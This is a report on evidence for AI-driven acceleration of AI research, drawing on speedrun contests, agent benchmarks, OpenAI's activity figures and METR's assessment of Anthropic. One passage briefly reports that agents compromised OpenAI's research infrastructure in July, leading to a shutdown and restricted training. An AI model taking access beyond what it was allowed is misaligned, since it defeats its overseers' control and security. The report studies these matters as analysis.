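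The rate of progress is itself uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess, after reviewing the evidence, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Published estimates disagree partly because companies seldom reveal how much compute they used, and because a method that compares similar models may rely on only a few of them. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain some of that increase in efficiency, but Epoch AI isn't sure they account for all of it.

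Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' calculations, if companies keep training larger Transformers of one fixed design, their advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer doesn't grow. Rapid algorithmic progress on record may therefore partly reflect growing compute, and faster research would not continue that part of the trend if compute stopped growing.

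### Slow corporations and estimates of acceleration

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies, each with total compute equal to 10 million years of work by one H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
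| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | like today's leading companies | all among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar in size, so they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who expects little speedup has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

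One explanation is that today's companies are near a balance point. A wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water, but would gain hardly anything from a hundred times the usual amount. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because the compute available for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet and researchers kept finding uses for it. But the largest models also grew. If progress depends on the number of experiments near that size, the number of useful experiments changed much less than the amount of compute.

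Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet progress did not slow down. This suggests that progress may not depend on the number of such experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that progress may also have continued because larger models made existing methods more valuable. Both explanations fit the history, because no company has kept its largest models the same size while multiplying its research labour.

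To use its compute in a week, SlowCorp would also need about 520 million chips, or 650,000 for each employee, and no existing research method could use that many well. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed other methods and might lose much less. The thought experiment can help check whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but the tenfold figure is a guess because nobody has observed such a company.

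Forethought's interviewees estimated that 900 times as much cognitive labour would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times faster. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, that much labour gives a factor of 30 at ρ = 0, about 10 at −0.2, 4.8 at −0.4 and 2 at −1. The interviewees' range therefore covers most of the disputed values of ρ and does little to narrow them. Forethought also interviewed only five people, whom it found through its own professional contacts.

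Davidson and Houlden used these interviews and several other methods to estimate how much faster software would improve immediately after AI systems took over all AI research:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Interviewees' estimates of the total | 10 |
| The same interviewees' estimates of separate gains, combined | 28 |
| Researchers' guesses about working with less compute | 21 |
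| *AI 2027*'s list of specific gains, for AI that only codes at a superhuman level | 5 |
| The same list, for a superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
| The square-root model | 15 |

They chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, lower than most of these figures, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. Their simulations also account for uncertainty about r and about how far software can improve before reaching fundamental limits. They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' progress in that time. "Progress" here includes the contribution of growing compute in recent years, so three years of progress from software alone would require about six years' worth of software improvements.

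These forecasts set ρ to 0, which means that limited compute slows research but never caps its speed. If ρ were −0.4, even the median initial speed-up of 8 would be impossible. Davidson accepts that a cap is possible but thinks it would matter only after software had improved by several orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI expects stronger compute bottlenecks because, if many large improvements were possible without more compute, researchers would probably have found some by now. But its own estimate of faster software progress would raise r several-fold, which points the other way, and better training data might bring gains that depend less on scale. The forecasts are closer than the arguments behind them. Epoch AI gives about a 15% chance that software could advance by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI research is automated. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of an advance of that size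 without more hardware.

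## Public contests that record repeated improvement, 2024 to 2026

Forecasts of faster AI research rely on guesses partly because companies seldom publish how many experiments they run or how much each one helps. Public contests provide these figures for very small models, which train in minutes, and anyone can check the results.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The contest started from a 45-minute run by Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original NanoGPT code.

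*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets a target loss of 3.28 on text that entrants keep out of training. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely next tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). Entrants may not change the stream of training text, but they may change the network, the software and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes). Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target (p < 0.01). Every record's code is public, and the next entrant usually starts from it.

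| Date | Record | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimiser |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention, a new software tool |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | several changes to attention and the optimiser |
| October 2025 | about 2 minutes 20 seconds | a series of small changes |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | a small software adjustment |
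| Spring 2026 | 81.2 seconds | an adjustable correction to attention |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | many changes submitted together |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | hints from a lookup table |

The latest record is about 400 times as fast as the baseline. Most of the early gain came from learning more from each token. By early 2025, training took one-fifteenth of the time and used about one-fourteenth of the tokens (0.73 billion instead of 10 billion), so faster processing of each token contributed little.

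In April 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that changes to the network's architecture dominated the early records. Attention and parallel processing became more important later, followed by optimisers and low-level chip code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by 16 changes made in 2025. Machine-learning changes saved about 19 seconds and engineering changes about 9.

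### Whether the gains shrank

Readers can calculate the size of each record from Jordan's list and the later list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). A change in the timing rules explains the small gap between the second and third rows.

| Stretch of the contest | Records | Median cut in time |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 3.57 minutes | 16 | 10% |
| 3.57 to 2.93 minutes | 4 | 4.8% |
| 181 to 113 seconds | 36 | 1.1% |
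| 113 to 67.6 seconds | 34 | 1.0% |
| 67.6 to 39.9 seconds | 1 | 41% |
| 39.9 to 6.7 seconds | 1 | 83% |

The median gain per record halved by January 2025. It fell to about 1% after the timing rules changed that February, and stayed there for about 70 records. METR's classification suggests that gains shrank because entrants had used up the ready-made improvements and had to find their own. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted techniques already developed elsewhere, and only one, Muon, was a new invention. Of the later records, 33% were inventions.

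A steady gain per record doesn't mean a steady gain per attempt, because failed attempts aren't listed. djdumpling (2026) and two fellow students at Yale tried about two dozen changes to find one that cut the time by 0.7%. Several promising ideas failed for reasons unrelated to learning. For instance, training on shorter sequences first should have saved about three seconds, but the software had to recompile whenever the length changed, which took more time than the shorter sequences saved.

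Random variation also limits what each experiment can show. In djdumpling's tests, removing 30 of 1,440 training steps raised the loss by about 0.0038, while the loss typically varied by 0.0014 between identical runs. That variation equals the effect of about 11 steps, or 0.8% of the training time, so a single run can barely detect the improvement in a typical record. The students therefore repeated promising experiments eight or ten times. As improvements shrink towards the size of the random variation, contestants need more runs to judge each change, even if each run gets faster.

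The latest record was a much larger improvement than the earlier small gains had suggested was possible. At 1% per record, an improvement of that size would have taken about 180 records. The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle while the chips trained the model. Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in a large body of text. If a passage ends with "If you prick us, do we not", the table suggests "bleed", and the model learns how much weight to give the table's suggestions.

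The record-setting model reaches the fixed target partly by looking text up in Brunborg's table, which draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the early 2025 record trained on. On some rare passages, its loss is 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without the table's hints. The hints greatly improve prediction, but reaching the target sooner doesn't show that the network itself learns six times faster.

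### AI agents as contestants

METR's April analysis covered 77 records by 36 contributors, up to March 2026. Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person:

- Hiverge improved the way the chips share work.
- Locus combined several steps of the loss calculation.
- Aster made memory access more efficient.
- Station changed the learning rate and started training on shorter sequences.

Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

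On Brunborg's list, each of these four records cut the time by 0.5% to 1.3%, about the usual amount. METR rated none of them as a deep idea, whereas people had invented Muon and a new form of attention. However, many recent human records were equally shallow, so four cases can't show that agents have worse ideas than people. METR also didn't know how much people had guided the agents or how many attempts failed before each success.

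Karpathy's "autoresearch" gives a count of attempts as well as successes. As VentureBeat describes it, an agent repeats the following cycle:

1. Read the training program and think of a change.
2. Edit the program and train a small model for a fixed time, typically five minutes.
3. Keep the change if the loss on held-out text has fallen, and otherwise undo it.

In one overnight run, 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a longer run in which the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these cut the time for a larger but still small model to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Each improvement saved about 0.6% on average, close to the gain from an ordinary speedrun record.

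About 3% of the experiments in the longer run yielded an improvement. A progress chart reproduced by Garry's List shows that 15 of 83 changes, or about 18%, were kept in a shorter run. The rate may have been lower in the longer run because easy improvements ran out, or because the two runs started from different programs.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a larger search in a separate version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants can change only the optimiser and related settings. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. The better agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

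The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods. But they relied on ideas people were publishing at the time, and staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. So the extra experiments helped the agents use existing ideas much more than they helped them find new ones.

### The expenditure horizon

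A count of experiments doesn't show whether agents are a cheaper way to make progress than people. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. METR estimated it for the speedrun as follows:

1. Choose a starting point. METR used the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds.
2. Estimate the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record, and raised those estimates by 58% to match the contributors' recollections. The result was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.
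3. Let an agent work alone from the same starting point, and record its progress against its total spending on the language model and chips.
4. Rerun the agent's solutions to remove improvements that were only luck.
5. Find the budget at which the agent's gain equals what people would achieve for the same money.

If g(x) is the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars, the horizon H is the point where

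g(H) = H ÷ 2,500.

METR tested six models, spending up to about $10,000 on each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, which is the spending level at which the agent and people would each gain about 1.3%. Its progress then flattened, and it gained about 1.5% over the whole run. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000 at METR's estimated rate. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs.

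METR compares the pattern to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach, but people can still reach higher branches. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain because the second copy looks for the same kinds of improvement.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
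| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The middle row could easily be wrong. Both contributors METR interviewed were unusually successful. One had spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which the estimate leaves out. Including that time would add about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours the two reported on average for the six records. METR's data end in April 2026, before the two very large records, and METR warns that the method works poorly when progress comes in jumps.

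The contest's maintainer thought about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be worth adding to the shared program. Other changes helped only with reaching the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. GPT-5.5 made about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting settings, but its most admired change was a faster way to load data, which it found by studying the timing of its training steps.

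METR's estimates of human effort also bear on whether ideas get harder to find. Each 1% gain cost only about $200 in the first records, when contributors could import known techniques. After that, the estimated effort per 1% gain stayed roughly constant while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Contributors said that good ideas had become scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved. This is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because it covers only a doubling in speed and relies mostly on a language model's guesses about effort, which matched contributors' reports poorly for individual records.

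### Later runs with newer models

Newer models did much better in the version that counts steps. In August 2026 Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compared 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. Each agent started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The table shows the best run for some of the models:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Days of agent time |
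|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

The two models with the longest horizons in METR's test rank last in Prime Intellect's results, so newer models probably have longer horizons. But Prime Intellect did not measure costs the way METR did, so its results can't be converted into horizons. Fable 5 also had diminishing returns, saving 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next week or so.

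Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared models after the same number of experiments, so speed alone doesn't explain the differences between models. Most models thought of similar ideas, but weaker ones often rejected a good idea after a single run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried old ideas after the program had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but better together. Autoresearch's rule of keeping every improvement and undoing everything else would miss such pairs.

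These comparisons are noisy. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs, which favours lucky ones. No run produced a fundamentally new method. In NanoGPT-Bench, another test Prime Intellect mentions, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days.

### Transfer to larger models

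Some speedrun improvements have also worked outside the contest. According to METR, the developers of the large language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon. Jordan also applied the October 2024 version of the speedrun to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the original size. Matching GPT-2's performance on a language test cost $233 instead of $576, a reduction by a factor of about 2.5. At the original size, the program was then about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, so much of the gain carried over to the larger model.

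Other improvements may suit only tiny models or very short runs. Jordan expects that some methods restricting the network's outputs will not scale. Autoresearch kept a change that halved the batch size, which fits more training steps into five minutes. A longer run might favour larger batches, because the critical batch size usually grows during training. The rare changes whose value depends on scale could also look unhelpful in a contest that always uses the same small model.

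The speedrun's cheap testing may not carry over to the largest models. METR's two contributors had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At a leading company, accurately measuring the effect of a change to pretraining may take millions of dollars of compute. The speedrun shows what people and agents can achieve when tests are quick and cheap, but it provides little evidence about how much faster they could improve the largest models.

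## Experiment counts and model progress inside AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The companies that train the largest models have begun to publish figures about their own research. Most of these figures measure activity, such as spending on AI agents, lines of code and numbers of experiments, which can rise without producing better models. Only a few measure how much better the next model is.

### Developers who felt faster

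From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real software tasks. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had sped them up by about 20%.

The developers also wrote more code when they could use AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reports that the ten who had tasks of both kinds, with AI allowed and without, added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per finished task when it was allowed. Anyone who counted lines of code or asked the developers would have concluded that the tools were saving time.

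The result applies to the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's. METR began a second trial that August with more developers and newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If half of a group worked twice as fast with AI and the other half worked 10% faster, the average gain would be 55%, but a trial without the first half would measure only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

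Companies often rely on surveys instead. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output in March 2026. That May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and gave the answers little weight because of the small sample, coarse questions and framing. The 2025 trial was another reason for caution, since its participants had been wrong even about the direction of the effect.

### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

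OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some of the most detailed published activity figures. They cover the company's whole research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. The top tenth were each using more than $7,000 a day. Agents worked fewer total hours than people until June, but by mid-August they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

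Researchers were also contributing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, the company's coding agent, rose alongside it, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. If a company triples its compute and its experiments stay the same size, each researcher can run three times as many without help from AI. It is therefore unclear from the count how much of the increase came from agents.

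The experiment count also doesn't show how much the company learned from each experiment. In the progress formula from the start of this report, it corresponds to cycles per month, not the average gain per cycle. Cheap agents could lower that average by making it easy to test ideas that a researcher would previously have rejected. They could also raise it by catching bugs before a run starts. OpenAI says overall progress probably won't keep pace with these activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

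Task success comes closer to measuring useful work. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked in their sessions. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figures also exclude sessions with unclear outcomes, which may be common in research.

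OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure. It estimated that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needs one task of each kind and the outcomes are independent, an agent completes both without help about 20% of the time.

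That unevenness limits how much the whole cycle can speed up. OpenAI describes research as a chain of steps that includes designing an improvement, writing tests for it, building the infrastructure to try it at scale, catching errors and adding the successful change to a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text agents produced in August, so people were still choosing most of the research directions.

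Agents seem to have shortened one common delay, the wait for technical help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent in minutes, instead of waiting for a colleague, finishes the cycle sooner even if the experiment itself takes as long as before.

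### Where the compute went when OpenAI restricted a model

OpenAI showed in the summer of 2026 how quickly a company can redirect compute. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning used much less compute while teams adapted to a more restricted system. Most of the compute still used for Astra-class models, the company's most capable, went to testing the new safety and security measures.

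A different restriction produced the clearest shift to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI began requiring higher-security systems for Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

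These percentages imply that other models had been using about three times as many chips as Astra:

- fall in Astra's use = 0.592 × A
- rise in other models' use = 0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A
- so O ≈ 2.9 × A

Here A is Astra's earlier use and O is that of the other models. The total therefore fell by only about 2%.

Researchers had other uses for the compute ready within days, which shows that it was scarce. The episode also makes experiment counts harder to interpret, because a company can keep its chips busy and its count high while its most important project is on hold. OpenAI's figures don't show how much the replacement experiments improved any model, and one week of data is too little to show whether the delay to Astra slowed the company's progress.

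### From lines of code to research speed

In an article about its own use of AI, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output per engineer had been roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. Claude wrote much of the additional code, and engineers directed and reviewed it. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

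Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. His conclusion is his own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. In the simplest version of his model, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, reading and discussing results:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa takes it to be one half. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

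This version assumes that researchers go on spending half their time coding. If code is of little use without more of the other work, they will shift time away from it as it becomes cheaper to produce. If code can replace some of the other work, they will spend more time on it. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with the constant-elasticity model, using code and other research work as the inputs instead of labour and compute:

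| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour needed for eight times the code | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. In the first row, coding has become more than 23 times faster, but the extra code is worth little. In the last row, coding is less than 5 times faster, but researchers gain more from each hour they move into it. The rows agree so closely partly because the increase in code happens to be eightfold. The elasticity would matter more if the increase were much larger or smaller.

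The choice of β matters more than it appears to in the table, because Kwa based the value on what people he asked found reasonable. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the simple formula would give a gain of 1.9.

The quality of the code is the larger uncertainty. AI probably speeds up writing unimportant code, such as a tool for viewing results, more than writing code that a major training run depends on. When Kwa allowed for this, the gain fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. The 2025 trial suggests, very roughly, 1.83 times as many. Dividing the increase in code by that figure leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, and the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write some code because writing it with AI is fun.

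Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he thinks newer models are not much wordier. Yet code per person rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. His central estimate is that coding agents alone multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5.

A gain of that size for researchers would speed up research by less, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed grows as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this rule, if researchers become 2.83 times as productive and compute stays the same, research becomes 1.77 times as fast. To double its speed, they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive. This helps reconcile the rise in code with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short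 of doubling its overall pace of progress.

All of these calculations start from a count of activity and depend on assumptions to reach a result. They show that a large rise in code is compatible with a moderate rise in research speed, but confirming that the models improved faster requires measuring the models themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic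 did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, though it did see benchmark scores for some of those models. The limited access matters because a company's best internal model can be months ahead of its best public one.

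METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index makes it possible to compare models across several years, when no single benchmark is useful for that long. A test that is hard for an early model may be trivial for a later one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to put models on a common scale, using mathematics benchmarks as an example. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b, and a sharpness, a. The chance of a correct answer is

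1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. A model one unit above that succeeds 73% of the time, and a model five units above it succeeds more than 99% of the time. A question that easy barely distinguishes the model from a better one, so comparing them requires harder questions. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150.

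METR compared the slope of Anthropic's scores before and after October 2025:

| Comparison | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

By the main estimate, Anthropic's models gained as much in one year as they would have in about two years at the earlier pace. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely scores on such tasks track usefulness in messier work.

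The confidence interval covers random variation in the scores under one method of analysis, and the wider range shows how much the estimate depends on the method. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

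METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. That would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, or about 0.3 of the 0.4 increase if it rose from 1 to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw early signs that this might soon change.

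Outsiders can't check the most important reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including details of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks. Midway through the work, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

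Members of the British parliament asked about the missing parts. White (2026) replied for Anthropic in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not release the information because it could help competitors, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic's agreement adds little independent support because the company supplied the data.

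In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether reasoning models explain the change

Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coding agents are unlikely to have caused. In April 2026 it examined four measures of capability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It guarded against overfitting by fitting each curve to the early data, testing how well the curve predicted later scores, then adding another observation and repeating the test.

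Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the length of software tasks that models can complete, and a mathematics index. Across the three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They appeared in 2024, when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning with checkable answers and to let models write out long reasoning before answering.

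The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Still, the pattern suggests that at least part of the acceleration is specific to tasks that suit reinforcement learning.

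The pseudonymous AI commentator nostalgebraist applied this explanation to Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, by separating the index by company. The industry's leading score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI, which was then ahead, sped up. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and the two doublings do not amount to a fourfold speedup for the industry. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024. Nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

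A change in which company leads can also make an industry appear to accelerate when no individual company is accelerating. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it follows a single company, but it can't show whether that company is catching up with methods that others already use.

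The 1.4-fold figure fits nostalgebraist's explanation fairly well. If OpenAI's models had already started improving faster before October 2025, including them would raise the earlier rate and make the later change look smaller. But METR's own two reasons could also account for the figure, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle the question either, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. METR saw separate compute figures for different kinds of training, so it may have evidence against this possibility, but it can't show that evidence in the public report.

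METR and nostalgebraist both think that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration, but they differ over what has sustained it. METR credits AI with most of the present pace, based on evidence that Anthropic removed. For readers outside the company, nostalgebraist's explanation remains a serious alternative because it requires only a change that has already happened elsewhere.

### One jump or a steeper trend

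The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the data as METR does. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, he grants that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they continue along a steeper line, and notes that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

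A single jump in scores can look like a faster trend. Suppose a company's score rises steadily by 15 points a year, with one extra jump of 6 points halfway through the year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the true rate, even though that rate is the same before and after the jump.

Another commentator, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to test several such possibilities. A jump alone could not explain the scores, but they fitted well if Mythos brought a jump and the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value. If the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, it was 1.69 times the earlier value. The delay is reasonable because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then train another with its help. dprkay suspects the rate was about 1.5 times the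 old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

These fits use few models and have wide error margins, so they can't establish when the rate changed. But they show that most of the acceleration remains even if Mythos was an unusually large step. Such a step could plausibly come from a larger model rather than from faster research.

Anthropic's researchers also gave different explanations in interviews. Of the eleven people METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic removed that factor from the report.

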